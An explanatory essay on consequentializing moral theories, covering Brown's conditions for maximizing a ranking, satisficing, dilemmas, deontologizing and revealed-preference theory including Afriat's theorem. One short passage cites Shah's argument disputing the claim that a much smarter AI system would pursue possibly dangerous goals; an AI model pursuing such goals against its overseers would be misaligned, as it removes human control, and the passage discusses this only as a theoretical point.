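Ordinary doubts can also violate the axiom. Suppose there is an even chance that you promised to return the book. If you did, returning it is best. If you didn't, lending it to Ann or to Ben is best, but you have no idea which of them needs it more. The probability of being the best option is then ½ for returning it and ¼ for each loan. If Ben is away, returning the book and lending it to Ann each have probability ½. The axiom then implies that the probability of returning it being the best of all three is ½ × ¾ = ⅜, but we assumed it was ½.

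Peterson says his approach is compatible with moral dilemmas because each option has some probability of ranking above the others. But if a moral theory implies that every option is wrong, maximizing u still permits whichever option has the highest number. So the function can represent someone's uncertainty about which option is best without reproducing the theory's conclusion.

### Brown on "the good"

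Brown raises a different problem for consequentializers. Even if they build a consequentialist theory that forbids exactly the acts that the ban on promise-breaking forbids, they may only have built a second theory. He compares this to hiring someone to paint a red house blue and finding that the painter has built a blue replica next door. The ban includes no claim about which outcomes are good, so it is unclear how it could have been a consequentialist theory.

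Brown suggests that consequentializers treat "the good" as a theoretical term, like "phlogiston", so that it names whatever ought to be maximized, if there is such a thing. Suppose the ban implies that an act is right if and only if it maximizes a certain quantity. Then that quantity is by definition the good, and the ban was already a form of consequentialism. This conclusion doesn't require a separate view about which outcomes are good in the everyday sense.

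To say that something "ought to be maximized" has to mean that maximizing it is both necessary and sufficient for acting rightly. If being necessary were enough, the number of integers would qualify, because no act can change how many integers there are, and so every act, right or wrong, maximizes that number.

On this reading, consequentialism is the claim that exactly one thing ought to be maximized. That claim could be false, just as the claim that phlogiston exists was false.

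This claim has consequences for verdicts. To work them out, Brown represents a choice by an agent i and a finite, nonempty set A of alternatives. Each alternative is a complete possible world, including the act that brings it about. He writes Rᵢ(A) for the set of alternatives that a theory permits i to choose from A. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that Rᵢ(A) always consists of the top-ranked members of A. Brown proves that this is so if and only if the theory meets three conditions, for all agents i and j and all sets A and B:

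- **Agent neutrality:** Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A).
- **No moral dilemmas:** Rᵢ(A) ≠ ∅.
- **Dominance:** if x and y both belong to A and to B, x ∈ Rᵢ(A) and y ∉ Rᵢ(A), then y ∉ Rᵢ(B).

In words, everyone facing the same alternatives may choose the same ones, at least one alternative is always permissible, and if y is wrong when x is available and permissible, y is wrong whenever x is available.

Maximizing a single ranking clearly satisfies all three conditions. To prove the converse, Brown ranks y at least as good as x if the theory permits y when x is the only other option. The hard part is showing that this ranking is transitive. Suppose z is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as x, but z is not at least as good as x. Then x is right and z is wrong when only those two are available, so by dominance z is also wrong when all three options are available. If y were right among the three, dominance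 would make z wrong against y alone, contradicting the assumption that z is at least as good as y. So y is wrong among the three, and by the same reasoning so is x. All three options are then wrong, so the theory produces a dilemma, which the conditions rule out.

### Theories that break the conditions

The ban on promise-breaking violates agent neutrality. If Abe has to choose between a world where he breaks a promise and Bert doesn't, and a world where Bert breaks one and Abe doesn't, the ban requires him to choose the second. If Bert has to choose between the same two worlds, it requires him to choose the first. No single ranking can fit both choices, because it would have to put each world above the other.

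This argument assumes that Abe and Bert could face a choice between the same two worlds, which Brown admits may be unrealistic. If no world is one that either of them could bring about, agent neutrality never applies, and the ban doesn't violate it. He leaves open the possibility that rejecting the assumption is also a way to consequentialize such theories.

Theories with absolute prohibitions can violate the second condition. Suikkanen, in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, discusses a man named David who has promised to call both his wife and a friend at exactly 5 p.m. He can call his wife, call his friend, or call neither. If breaking a promise is always wrong, all three options are wrong. But a complete and transitive ranking of three outcomes always has at least one at the top, and consequentialism permits David to bring it about.

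Brown's main example of a theory that violates dominance is a version of satisficing, the view that an outcome only needs to be good enough. This version permits an act if its total welfare is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative.

| World | Total welfare | Verdict when the options are w₁, w₂, w₃ | Verdict when the options are w₁, w₂, w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 100 | Right | Right |
| w₂ | 80 | Wrong | Right |
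| w₃ | 120 | Right | Not available |
| w₄ | 60 | Not available | Wrong |

When w₃ is available, an act needs a total of at least 96, so w₁ is good enough and w₂ isn't. Without w₃, an act needs only 80, so both are good enough. A ranking that fits the first verdicts must place w₁ above w₂, while one that fits the second must rank them equally.

Brown also constructs a theory for people who like utilitarianism but think that we can't compare one person's welfare with another's. It forbids an act only if some alternative would be better for at least one person and worse for nobody. Suppose option A would give two people welfare levels of (2, 0), option B (0, 1) and option C (1, 0). C is wrong because A is better for one person and no worse for the other, while A and B are both right. If we remove A, then B and C are both right. Dominance doesn't allow C to be wrong in the first case and right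 in the second when B is available and right in both.

Satisficers reject "the good" in the sense that they deny there is anything that all and only right acts maximize. They still agree with utilitarians that more welfare is better in the everyday sense. Brown thinks this sense of "the good" as what ought to be maximized also helps defenders of common-sense morality. Dreier worried that they sound paradoxical when they say that we must sometimes do less good than we could. They can reply that, in this sense, "the good" doesn't exist.

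### Allowing more kinds of ranking

Consequentializers can reply that Brown defines consequentialism too narrowly. The obvious way to broaden the definition is to let the ranking differ from person to person, as it did for Abe and Bert. Brown considers describing this as maximizing a single thing. Two runners in a race have the same goal, winning, although each achieves it by finishing ahead of the other. Similarly, Abe and Bert might both aim to keep their own promises.

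We can represent the ban by ranking pairs of a world and a person. Brown objects that such a ranking is never unique. Nobody has to choose between a world from Abe's position and a world from Bert's, so we can change how those pairs compare without changing any verdict. If consequentialism requires exactly one ranking, agent-relative consequentialism contradicts itself.

This objection depends heavily on the word "exactly". The comparisons we can freely change are ones that no choice ever uses. If we drop them and give each person a separate ranking, Brown's proof shows that each person's ranking is unique, as long as the other two conditions hold. Abe's ban can therefore count as maximizing if we accept that each person has a different thing to maximize. Brown would say that this abandons the idea of *the* good, and that is a real concession. Dreier argued that the contrast between agent-neutral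 and agent-centered theories matters more than the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

We could accommodate satisficing in a similar way by saying that w₁ is better than w₂ when w₃ is available but no better when w₃ is unavailable. This weakens maximization much more, because a ranking that can change with every set of options can match any verdicts, provided that at least one option is always permissible. Describing outcomes so fully that none of them appears in two different choices has the same effect, as with the slices of cake in Sen's example.

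A less drastic option is to allow incomplete rankings and permit any act that no alternative beats. Satisficing then fits if we say that one outcome beats another only when the second has less than 0.8 times the welfare of the first. Brown again replies that the ranking isn't unique, since we could treat two worlds with equal welfare as either equally good or incomparable without changing any verdict.

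### Making room for dilemmas

Incomplete rankings can also produce dilemmas, but only under a stricter rule that permits an act only if its outcome is at least as good as every alternative's. If David's two calls are incomparable, neither is at least as good as the other, so both are wrong. Brown argues that this rule isn't really maximizing. Suppose someone promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain, second to none, and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. If Stonehenge is more impressive, they have broken the promise. But if the two are incomparable, you have no complaint, because nothing in Britain is more impressive than what you saw. Likewise, an act is one of the best available if no alternative is better, and a consequentialist should permit it.

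Peterson suggests cyclic rankings as another way to get dilemmas. If A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, then each option is outranked by another, so all three are wrong. But this fits David's case poorly. Unless his two calls can each outrank the other, a cycle has to include calling neither, which must then outrank one of the calls. Suppose it outranks calling his wife. Then if his only options were calling her and calling nobody, he would have to call nobody. Cycles also don't help with dilemmas between just two options.

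Suikkanen examines five ways of building dilemmas into consequentialism. He thinks any of them can match a theory's verdicts if we add enough assumptions. But he objects that with ordinary assumptions they produce dilemmas in the wrong cases, and that the only reason to accept the extra assumptions is that they produce dilemmas in the right cases.

He first considers the possibility that keeping promises and preventing pain are incomparable values. Suppose you promise to meet a friend at a café, and then a demon tells you that if you go, your friend will suffer 20 years of excruciating pain. On the stricter rule this is a dilemma, though it seems obvious that you should stay away. We could say that the two values are incomparable only when the amounts at stake are in a certain range, but we would have to choose the range by looking at which cases seem to be dilemmas.

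Another method is to require that outcomes reach some minimum value. Suppose someone has tricked you into pressing a button. If you let go, Timothy's arm will break, and if you don't, five billion people will die. If both outcomes fall below the minimum, both acts are wrong, yet you should clearly let go. Requiring the best act to be much better than the next best, say by 15 per cent, is even less plausible, because it would make it wrong to buy any of several chocolate bars that are about equally good.

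We might instead rank outcomes twice, once by how good they are relative to David's wife and once by how good they are relative to his friend, and permit only what comes top in both rankings. But then buying soap is also a dilemma, because different brands are better for different manufacturers.

A more ingenious proposal lets the ranking depend on what the agent actually does. Suppose we rank outcomes by how well they satisfy the preferences of people who actually exist. A couple wants a child, but the child would wish very strongly never to have existed. If they have the child, not having it would have been better. If they don't, the child's preferences don't count and having it would have been better, so they act wrongly either way. But David's phone calls don't affect who exists or what anyone prefers, so this account doesn't make his situation a dilemma.

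The last method adds impossible acts to the list of options. Calling both people at once would be better than anything David can do, which makes everything he can do wrong. But in almost any situation, some impossible act would be better than all the possible ones. We could include impossible acts only when it is the agent's fault that they are impossible. This would cover David, who forgot his earlier promise, but not the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, who is forced to choose which of her children will die.

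### The price of each concession

We can measure the effect of these concessions by counting patterns of verdicts. With one person and three outcomes, there are three choices between two outcomes and one choice among all three, ignoring choices with only one option. If a theory may permit any combination of the options in each choice, including none of them, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 512 possible patterns.

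| Kind of ranking | Which acts are permissible | Patterns it can match |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive | Those at the top | 13 |
| Transitive, possibly incomplete | Those that no alternative beats | 19 |
| Possibly cyclic | Those that no alternative beats | 27 |
| Transitive, possibly incomplete | Those at least as good as every alternative | 29 |
| A separate complete ranking for each set of options | Those at the top | 189 |

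Even cyclic and incomplete rankings exclude more than nine-tenths of the patterns. Using a separate ranking for each set of options excludes only patterns with dilemmas. In every row, specifying the ranking or rankings leaves just one pattern.

To measure the effect of agent-relative rankings, we have to count patterns for two people, who together have 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible patterns. A complete ranking shared by both people can match 13 of these, and separate complete rankings can match 13 × 13 = 169. Allowing separate rankings, as Abe's case requires, therefore removes any connection between what Abe and Bert may do, but it leaves each person's own choices as constrained as before.

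Consequentializers can also dismiss the theories that don't fit instead of making concessions. Dreier does this with theories on which every available act can be wrong, and Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, claims only that any *plausible* non-consequentialist theory can be consequentialized. This preserves all of consequentialism's content, because it admits that some theories are incompatible with it. But the consequentializer then needs a reason to think these theories implausible other than their failure to fit, because if "plausible" just meant "possible to consequentialize", Portmore's claim would itself be a tautology.

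Brown also finds moral dilemmas implausible. Whether they are possible is a substantive question, so he thinks ruling them out counts in consequentialism's favor. He is less confident that it is right to rule out agent-relative theories such as the ban on promise-breaking.

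## Deriving the same verdicts from a duty or from God's will

Conversely, a theory of duty can be made to give utilitarian verdicts. On one interpretation, Kantians hold that an act is right if and only if it shows proper respect for humanity. We get Bentham's verdicts from this principle by assuming that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure minus pain. On the resulting Kantian theory, the judge must convict the innocent man whenever that yields the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, because any other act would fail to show proper respect for humanity.

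A theory based on God's will can also give the same verdicts as utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, which it associates with William Paley, that acts are right because they accord with God's will, and that God, being perfectly good, wants everyone to maximize happiness.

Suppose that on one theory acts are right because they have feature F, and on a rival theory they are right because they have feature G. We can give the first theory the rival's verdicts by keeping its explanation and adding that an act has F if and only if it has G. The only condition is that it must be possible for exactly the same acts to have F and G.

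Some principles fail the condition. Baumann imagines a theory that specifies who God's chosen people are and holds that acts are right because they benefit those people. Suppose an act would give outsiders 10 units of welfare and cost the chosen people 3. Utilitarianism requires the act if the alternative is to do nothing. The other theory can't require it, because the act harms the chosen people and the theory fixes who they are.

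"Respect humanity" and "obey God" can match more verdicts because they leave open what respect requires and what God wills, just as consequentialism leaves open how to rank outcomes. Bentham's principle, like the one about the chosen people, leaves less open, since "maximize pleasure" can't forbid breaking a promise when that would produce more pleasure. So the flexibility that critics complain of belongs to unspecific principles in any tradition, and Bentham's utilitarianism has very little of it.

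### Turning outcomes into duties

Philosophers call this reverse procedure "deontologizing", after deontology, the family of theories that base morality on duties and prohibitions. *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?* (Sachs 2008) gives a method that always works. We write each verdict we want to match as a commandment. If killing Jones would be wrong, the list includes "Don't kill Jones". Such a list can even forbid every available act, which no complete ranking of outcomes can do.

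Baumann notes that the result is barely recognizable as a moral theory, and that Shelly Kagan compared a similar list to a shopping list. Baumann suggests making it more general by using what Ross called prima facie duties, which can outweigh one another. Suppose keeping a promise would produce 10 units of welfare. Under utilitarianism, we should keep it if breaking it would produce 8 and break it if breaking it would produce 12. A deontologizer can say that the duty to keep promises outweighs the duty to help people in the first case but not in the second. She adds that acts which follow the weightier duty are right because they treat humanity as an end in itself. Baumann is fairly optimistic about this approach but admits that the result may be less systematic than traditional theories. If the deontologizer has to calculate the welfare totals before she can tell which duty is weightier,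 she doesn't yet get any guidance from the duties themselves.

Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, avoids lists by ranking acts instead of outcomes. An egoist normally says that I ought to bring about the outcome that is best for me. Hurley's version gives the same verdicts but says that I ought to perform the best act, meaning the one that good reasons decisively support. The only good reasons, in this version, are facts about what promotes the best outcome for me. A Kantian can use the same framework and say that there are also good reasons to respect people, whatever the outcome.

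### The argument from absorbing rivals

If each tradition can copy the others' verdicts, consequentialists need some other reason to prefer their own version. Their usual argument starts from the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, an idea that attracts even many people who reject utilitarianism. Theories that forbid killing one person to save five give more believable verdicts than utilitarianism does, but they have to give up this idea. A consequentialist theory rewritten to give the same verdicts would have both advantages. Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that this argument succeeds only if the idea is compelling, if it survives the rewriting, and if the rewriting loses nothing equally compelling.

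Sachs thinks that opponents can take the same advantage for themselves. Once the consequentializer has produced a ranking that fits a ban on killing, a defender of the ban can adopt that ranking too. She can agree that bringing about the top-ranked outcome is always permissible, while denying that its rank is what makes the act permissible. (This may not work for someone like Ross, whose theory already includes claims about which outcomes are better.)

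Consequentialists can respond by including the explanation in the compelling idea. According to the encyclopedia, Portmore's version is that acts are right or wrong because of the agent's reasons for preferring their outcomes. A defender of the ban can't adopt that claim without giving up her own explanation, and the encyclopedia reports that Sachs accepts this limit on his argument. But the new version is more controversial than the original, because many people who feel that it must be all right to do what is best have no view about whether reasons for acting derive from reasons for preferring.

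Hurley thinks the original idea, "It is always permissible to do what is best", is ambiguous because "best" may refer to the act or the outcome. If it means the best act, almost everyone can accept it, including someone who thinks the best thing I can do is refuse to kill one person even though two others will then commit murder. If it means the best outcome, only consequentialists accept it, and it is exactly what their opponents dispute. Hurley concludes that the idea owes much of its appeal to the first reading and so can't support consequentialism without further argument.

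Schroeder suspects that the rewriting loses something. Contractualists think an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. They may find this explanation of wrongness more attractive than the idea about outcomes, but a consequentialist copy of their theory would have to replace the first with the second. Schroeder doesn't see how either side could prove that its idea is more attractive, so he thinks the argument for absorbing rivals will remain a "helpful suggestion".

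### Muñoz on killing and letting die

In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) argues that building a ban on killing into consequentialism undermines the reason for being a consequentialist. In his main example, you can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge to his death. Consequentializers say that pushing him is wrong because killing is bad in itself, and bad enough to outweigh the benefit of four fewer deaths.

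Muñoz thinks people find consequentialism compelling because they assume that to act is simply to produce an outcome. If so, only a bad outcome could make an act wrong. He compares action with belief. If a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, the money may be a reason to get yourself hypnotized, but it isn't the right kind of reason for the belief itself, because beliefs are supposed to fit the facts. If some acts are also responses to existing facts, such as a promise or a person's rights, an act could be wrong even if it had the best outcome.

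He then argues that anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die must reject the assumption. Imagine a villain who can make people vanish at will. In one case, five people are about to vanish, and he saves them by making a sixth vanish. In another, all six are about to vanish, and he saves the five when he could have saved the one instead. In both cases, five people survive and one is gone. So if acts differ only in their effects, neither act can be worse than the other, but a ban on killing rules out only the first.

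A consequentializer might object that the outcomes differ because only the first includes a killing. Muñoz replies that this assumes the two acts are different, when the question is what makes them different. If something other than what they produce makes them different, such as a failure to respect someone's rights, then outcomes aren't all that matters about acts.

The weaker part of the argument is that consequentialism is compelling only to people who think of action this way. Muñoz allows that a consequentializer could find another argument for the theory, or argue that promises and rights give us no reasons of their own. His objection also doesn't apply to people who rewrite theories for other purposes.

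### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Dreier thinks a consequentialist theory and a non-consequentialist one don't disagree if they give the same verdict on every possible act, just as someone who says that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius doesn't disagree with someone who says 212 degrees Fahrenheit. He imagines one person who says that equality helps to make acts right but isn't itself good, and another who calls it a good feature of outcomes. If equality counts for exactly as much in both theories, he thinks the two people would soon realize that they differ only in how they use the word "good".

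More generally, Dreier suspects that we have no idea of a good outcome that is independent of our idea of what to choose. Schroeder points out that this would ruin the argument from absorbing rivals. If "the best outcome" just meant "the outcome to choose", it would be true by definition that we may bring about the best outcome, and that could hardly be a reason to prefer consequentialism to any other theory. Consequentializers therefore cannot use both Dreier's argument and the argument from absorbing rivals. Dreier does not object to deontologizing, because he considers it only another change of notation.

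Schroeder thinks many deontologists do have a separate idea of a good outcome. He borrows a theory from Robert Nozick under which we must maximize the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss, while the ban only divides acts into forbidden and permitted ones. If sacrificing someone would raise total happiness from 60 to 100, a believer in this theory can say that the outcome would be better but the act would still be wrong. She has different grounds for the two judgements, so it is hard to see the difference between them as merely verbal.

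The encyclopedia uses an example from Frank Jackson to show that people can agree completely about outcomes and still disagree about what to do. If I raise both arms, something wonderful will happen. If I raise only my left, something dreadful will happen, and if I raise only my right or neither, the outcome will be acceptable. I could raise both, but I know that if I raise my left arm I won't raise my right. Some philosophers say I ought not to raise my left arm, because something dreadful would happen if I did, while others say I ought to raise it, because doing so is part of the best thing I could do.

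### If God willed cruelty

Two theories can also give the same verdicts but explain them differently. Suppose a utilitarian thinks acts are right because they maximize happiness, while a believer thinks they are right because God wills them. If the believer also thinks God wants us to maximize happiness, the two agree about every act. But if both became convinced that God actually wants us to torture children for fun, the believer would have to conclude that this is right, and the utilitarian wouldn't.

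The believer may reply that a perfectly good God couldn't want this, so the verdicts never differ. Even so, the example shows that the two people would revise their moral views in response to different discoveries. By contrast, no discovery could make someone revise a temperature in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. Someone who learned that water boils at 90 degrees Celsius on a mountain would have to accept that it boils there at 194 degrees Fahrenheit.

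Baumann makes a similar point about explanation in general. Suppose that, necessarily, an act treats people as ends in themselves if and only if it has the highest-ranked outcome. A Kantian can still say that the act is right because of how it treats people, and a consequentialist that it is right because of its outcome. Their explanations can differ because explanation, unlike equivalence, isn't symmetric.

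Dreier could answer that we can rewrite explanations as well as verdicts, for example by counting disrespect to a person as one of an act's bad consequences. Baumann replies with an example that Schroeder takes from Frances Kamm. Kamm thinks killing is wrong because people are inviolable, meaning that nobody may violate them. Nothing we do, including preventing violations, can make people more or less inviolable. A theory that counts violations as bad therefore gives a different explanation from Kamm's.

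Baumann concludes that this is what philosophers of science call underdetermination, where two incompatible theories fit all the same observations. Here the verdicts are the observations, and they don't settle which explanation is correct. He doesn't claim to have refuted Dreier, but he thinks most people find it easier to believe that the theories really differ than that only verdicts matter.

On this reading, consequentialism isn't a tautology even if it can match any set of verdicts, because it still makes a claim about why acts are right that a Kantian denies. Baumann adds that if the ability to match other theories' verdicts made a tradition empty, deontology would be empty too. And if that ability showed that everyone is really a consequentialist, it would also show that everyone is a Kantian and a contractualist.

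### The gangster who pays for his coffee

In a later paper, *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, Hurley denies that consequentialists can match even the verdicts of standard rival theories. Derek Parfit described a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee only because it suits him. An honest customer pays because she owes the money. Both do the right thing, but Hurley argues that Aristotle and Kant would add that only the customer acts rightly, because only she pays for the right reasons.

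A ranking that puts paying above not paying does not capture this second verdict. A consequentialist could call the verdict a judgement about the gangster's character rather than his act. Hurley compares the case to the difference between knowledge and a lucky true belief, which traditional theories treat as a difference between the beliefs themselves. The gangster's reasons also affect what he does, since he would walk out without paying if he noticed the security camera was broken.

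The consequentialist can instead include the agent's reasons in the outcome, so that paying from honesty ranks above paying from self-interest. Hurley accepts that this gives the right verdicts but objects that it merely repeats the original theory, because the best outcome is now that someone acts rightly. The objection is fair if paying from honesty ranks higher only because it is right, since the ranking then can't explain why it is right. To avoid this circle, the consequentialist needs some other basis for the ranking.

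### The Coherentist Procedure

Portmore's Coherentist Procedure is meant to provide one. It holds fixed the principle that one act is morally better than another if and only if its outcome ranks higher, where outcomes are ranked by what the agent ought to prefer. We start with our judgements about what people ought to do and what they ought to prefer. Where these conflict with the principle, we revise either kind of judgement, taking our other beliefs into account, until everything fits together acceptably, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

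The procedure works only if our judgements about preferences aren't just copies of our judgements about acts. The encyclopedia gives an example in which they differ. A man called Sergio can rescue only one of two groups, and my drowning child is in the smaller one. It seems that Sergio ought to rescue the larger group, but that I ought to prefer that he rescue the smaller one.

Nozick and others have called consequentialized theories gimmicky. The charge is fair if a consequentializer ranks the outcome in which Abe keeps his promise above the one in which he breaks it only to get the verdict that he must not break it. The Coherentist Procedure requires a reason for the ranking that doesn't depend on that verdict. Portmore points to Abe's special responsibility for his own promises, which means he should blame himself more for breaking one than for letting Bert and Carl break theirs. Opponents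 of consequentialism such as Bernard Williams also accept this kind of responsibility, so consequentializers didn't invent it to rescue their theory.

Unlike the Footian Procedure, it can also reject a verdict, as it might in the case of the daughter and the police. The finished theory may therefore disagree with the one it was meant to copy.

But the procedure relies heavily on the principle it holds fixed. Schroeder points out that someone may be firmly convinced both that an act is wrong and that she ought to prefer its outcome. She could give up either conviction, or the principle that connects them. Portmore defends the principle by claiming that reasons for acting derive from reasons for preferring outcomes. Schroeder says Portmore admits that his case for this claim is largely intuitive.

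Opponents also object that consequentializing gets the order of explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt and Ross both argued that promise-breaking is bad only because it is wrong. Christopher Howard gives a more recent version, using a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He objects that the consequentializer has to attribute the wrongness of killing to a self-indulgent preference for keeping your own hands clean, when the real explanation is the value of the person you would kill.

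The encyclopedia replies that an explanation can start from the victim and still include your preferences as a step. Because the victim has value, you owe him respect, so you ought to prefer not to use him as a mere means, and therefore it would be wrong to kill him. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but it doesn't show that the step about preferences is needed, because a Kantian can infer directly from the respect you owe him that killing him is wrong.

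### Extending a duty to risky choices

People can also use a consequentialist version of a theory without believing it. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whom the encyclopedia quotes, does this to apply decision theory to his duty-based view. He represents the view's verdicts for cases where the agent knows all the facts, then uses that representation to work out what she should do when she doesn't. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele also build models of this kind, and they acknowledge that the models misrepresent or obscure a deontologist's reasons. They aren't trying to explain why acts are right, so the charge of gimmickry isn't an objection to what they do.

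Suppose a theory forbids killing one person to save fewer than 50, requires killing one to save more than 50, and permits either choice at exactly 50. A fire chief can save some trapped people by blowing up a house to stop a fire from spreading. If the house is empty, she must do it. But there is a 10 per cent chance that someone is asleep inside, and the theory has no rule for handling risks.

We can represent the theory by giving a killing a value of −50 and each death that the chief fails to prevent a value of −1. Blowing up the house then has an expected value of 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × 0 = −5. If five people are trapped, doing nothing also has a value of −5, so she is permitted to blow up the house. If only four are trapped, she is not permitted to, because doing nothing has a higher value of −4.

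But other functions match the original verdicts equally well. We could give a killing a value of −2,500 and subtract the square of the number of deaths she fails to prevent. Or we could use the 1-and-0 construction, which amounts to choosing the act most likely to be right.

| Values | Fewest trapped people for whom she may blow up the house |
|---|---|
| 1 for a right act, 0 for a wrong one | 1 |
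| −50 for a killing, −1 for each death not prevented | 5 |
| −2,500 for a killing, minus the square of the number of deaths not prevented | 16 |

All three functions agree about what to do when the chief knows whether the house is empty, but they disagree about the risky case. The theory's original verdicts don't settle that case. We also need to know how much worse some outcomes are than others, which is cardinal information. A deontologist who can supply it learns something new about what her theory implies. If she picks the numbers arbitrarily, the answer about the fire will be arbitrary too.

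Some deontologists would reject the whole exercise. Colyvan, Cox and Steele ask how to rank an act that is equally likely to fulfil an obligation or be morally neutral. Schroeder replies that many Kantians judge an act by the principle on which the agent acts. On this view, the agent knows her principle, and the act either fulfils her obligation or doesn't, so there is no probability to calculate. Schroeder finds Lazar's project more promising because it aims only to help certain theories deal with uncertainty.

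Schroeder also warns that a convenient representation can influence decisions. Health economists often measure the burden of disease in disability-adjusted life years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. In 1996 Christopher Murray cited a lot of evidence that most people care how health is distributed, but he left distribution out of the calculations because the evidence was conflicting. On a simple count of healthy years, giving 10 years to one person beats giving 3 years each to three people. Economists know how to adjust the count, but Schroeder says they seldom do, and officials may use the results without realizing that distribution was left out.

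## Describing any pattern of choices as maximizing utility

Economists describe shoppers and investors as maximizing utility without implying that they act morally, and critics make the same complaint about this use. They say that if a utility function can take any form, telling people to maximize one demands only "trivial consistency", which any behaviour would have.

A version of the 1-and-0 construction supports them. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, starts from an agent's policy, a rule that gives its action after every possible history of the world up to that point. For any history h and action a, let

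U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 if it wouldn't.

The agent scores 1 at every step and would score less if it ever did anything else, so it maximizes U whatever its policy is. An example from Shah is a robot that constantly twitches. It scores 10 over ten steps, but would have scored 8 if it had held still for two of them.

Shah was disputing the argument that an AI system much smarter than us would pursue goals, perhaps dangerous ones, because we should expect it to maximize expected utility. But the twitching robot also maximizes expected utility, and it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

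The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't rule out any pattern of choices by an agent that knows exactly what each action leads to. Most of the theorem's conditions are about lotteries, and Shah notes that without uncertainty they require only that the agent's preferences be transitive. Preferences over whole histories can always meet that requirement, because the same whole history is never an option twice.

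The theorem excludes more patterns of choice if outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, because the same snapshot can appear in many choices. But snapshots leave out things people care about. For example, a snapshot may not show whether a man earned or stole the money in his pocket.

### Circular explanations

The economist Joan Robinson complained in *Economic Philosophy* (1962) that utility was a concept of "impregnable circularity". People buy goods because they have utility, and we know that they have utility because people buy them. She was right about a single purchase, because if our only evidence that a loaf has utility for someone is that he bought it, its utility can't explain the purchase.

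Amartya Sen pointed out in *Rational Fools* (1977) that if economists define what you prefer as whatever you choose, and your utility as a number representing your preferences, then egoists and altruists alike maximize their own utility. He remarked that you can hardly avoid doing so except by being inconsistent. He was mainly worried about economists then treating this number as a measure of how well off you are. If hearing about torture makes you miserable, campaigning against it may relieve your misery. But you might campaign only because you think torture is wrong, and be worse off for the effort. A function that fits your choices ranks campaigning above staying at home in both cases, so a utilitarian can't use it to measure your welfare.

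In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper makes a more general argument about the Humean view that reason doesn't tell us what to want for its own sake. If people may have any ultimate ends at all, any behaviour counts as maximizing utility, because we can always credit the person with an end that the behaviour serves. The utility-maximizing model then covers everything people do, but it is vacuous. Piper argues that the model has to exclude some ends to classify any behaviour as irrational, and then it no longer covers everything.

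Humeans can reply that a person's ends at least have to fit together. Piper considers this reply in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, using the example of a gambling addict who puts winning the lottery above everything else and so loses the money he needs for any of his aims. He seems to fail by his own standards. But suppose someone puts all his ends in a coherent order and then pursues something that conflicts with it. We could call him irrational, or we could say he has changed his priorities. Anyone who identifies preferences with choices has to say he has changed them, since the new choice is conclusive evidence of a new order, and this means nobody can ever violate his own order.

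This defence works only if priorities can change from one choice to the next. If we hold priorities fixed for a while, and also fix what people are choosing between, some sets of choices fit no utility function, even when we allow almost any ends.

### Two shopping trips

In 1938 Paul Samuelson showed that economists could study rational choice using only people's observed choices, an approach called revealed preference theory. Suppose a shopper buys only bread and milk. On Monday a loaf costs 1 and a carton of milk costs 2, and she buys 2 loaves and 4 cartons. On Tuesday a loaf costs 2 and a carton costs 1, and she buys 4 loaves and 2 cartons. She spends 10 each day, when the other day's basket would have cost her 8.

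We can write each basket as a pair, with loaves first. Suppose she is maximizing an increasing utility function u, so that more of either good is better if the amount of the other stays the same. On Monday she could have afforded (4, 3), so

u(2, 4) ≥ u(4, 3) > u(4, 2).

On Tuesday she could have afforded (3, 4), so

u(4, 2) ≥ u(3, 4) > u(2, 4).

Each basket would have to be better than the other, so no increasing function fits.

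Each purchase makes sense by itself. Someone who always wants two cartons with each loaf would buy what she bought on Monday, and someone who always wants two loaves with each carton would buy what she bought on Tuesday. But once there is a second purchase, the explanation is no longer circular in the way Robinson described, because the second purchase can conflict with the preference that the first one revealed.

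The word "increasing" is essential because a function that gives every basket the same number fits any purchases, since it describes someone who doesn't care what she gets. So Piper is right that the theory needs some limit on ends, but the limit can be very weak. The shopper only has to prefer having more of each good, and she may value milk a thousand times as much as bread, or the reverse.

### Afriat's theorem

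With more than two purchases, conflicts can also arise through a chain of preferences. A shopper directly reveals a preference for x over y if she buys x when y costs no more. She indirectly reveals one if a series of direct preferences leads from x to y. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if she reveals a preference for x over y in either way, she never buys y when x costs less.

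Sidney Afriat proved in 1967, in a theorem that Hal Varian later refined, that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave, increasing utility function fits it. (Concavity implies that an extra carton is never worth more to her when she already has plenty than when she has few.)

The proof turns the purchases into a set of inequalities. Let xᵢ be the basket she buys on day i, pᵢ the prices that day, and pᵢ·x the cost of basket x at those prices. We look for a number Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each day such that, for every pair of days,

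Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ).

Here Uᵢ is the utility of the basket from day i, and λⱼ is roughly what an extra unit of money is worth to the shopper on day j. For her choices, the inequalities are U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

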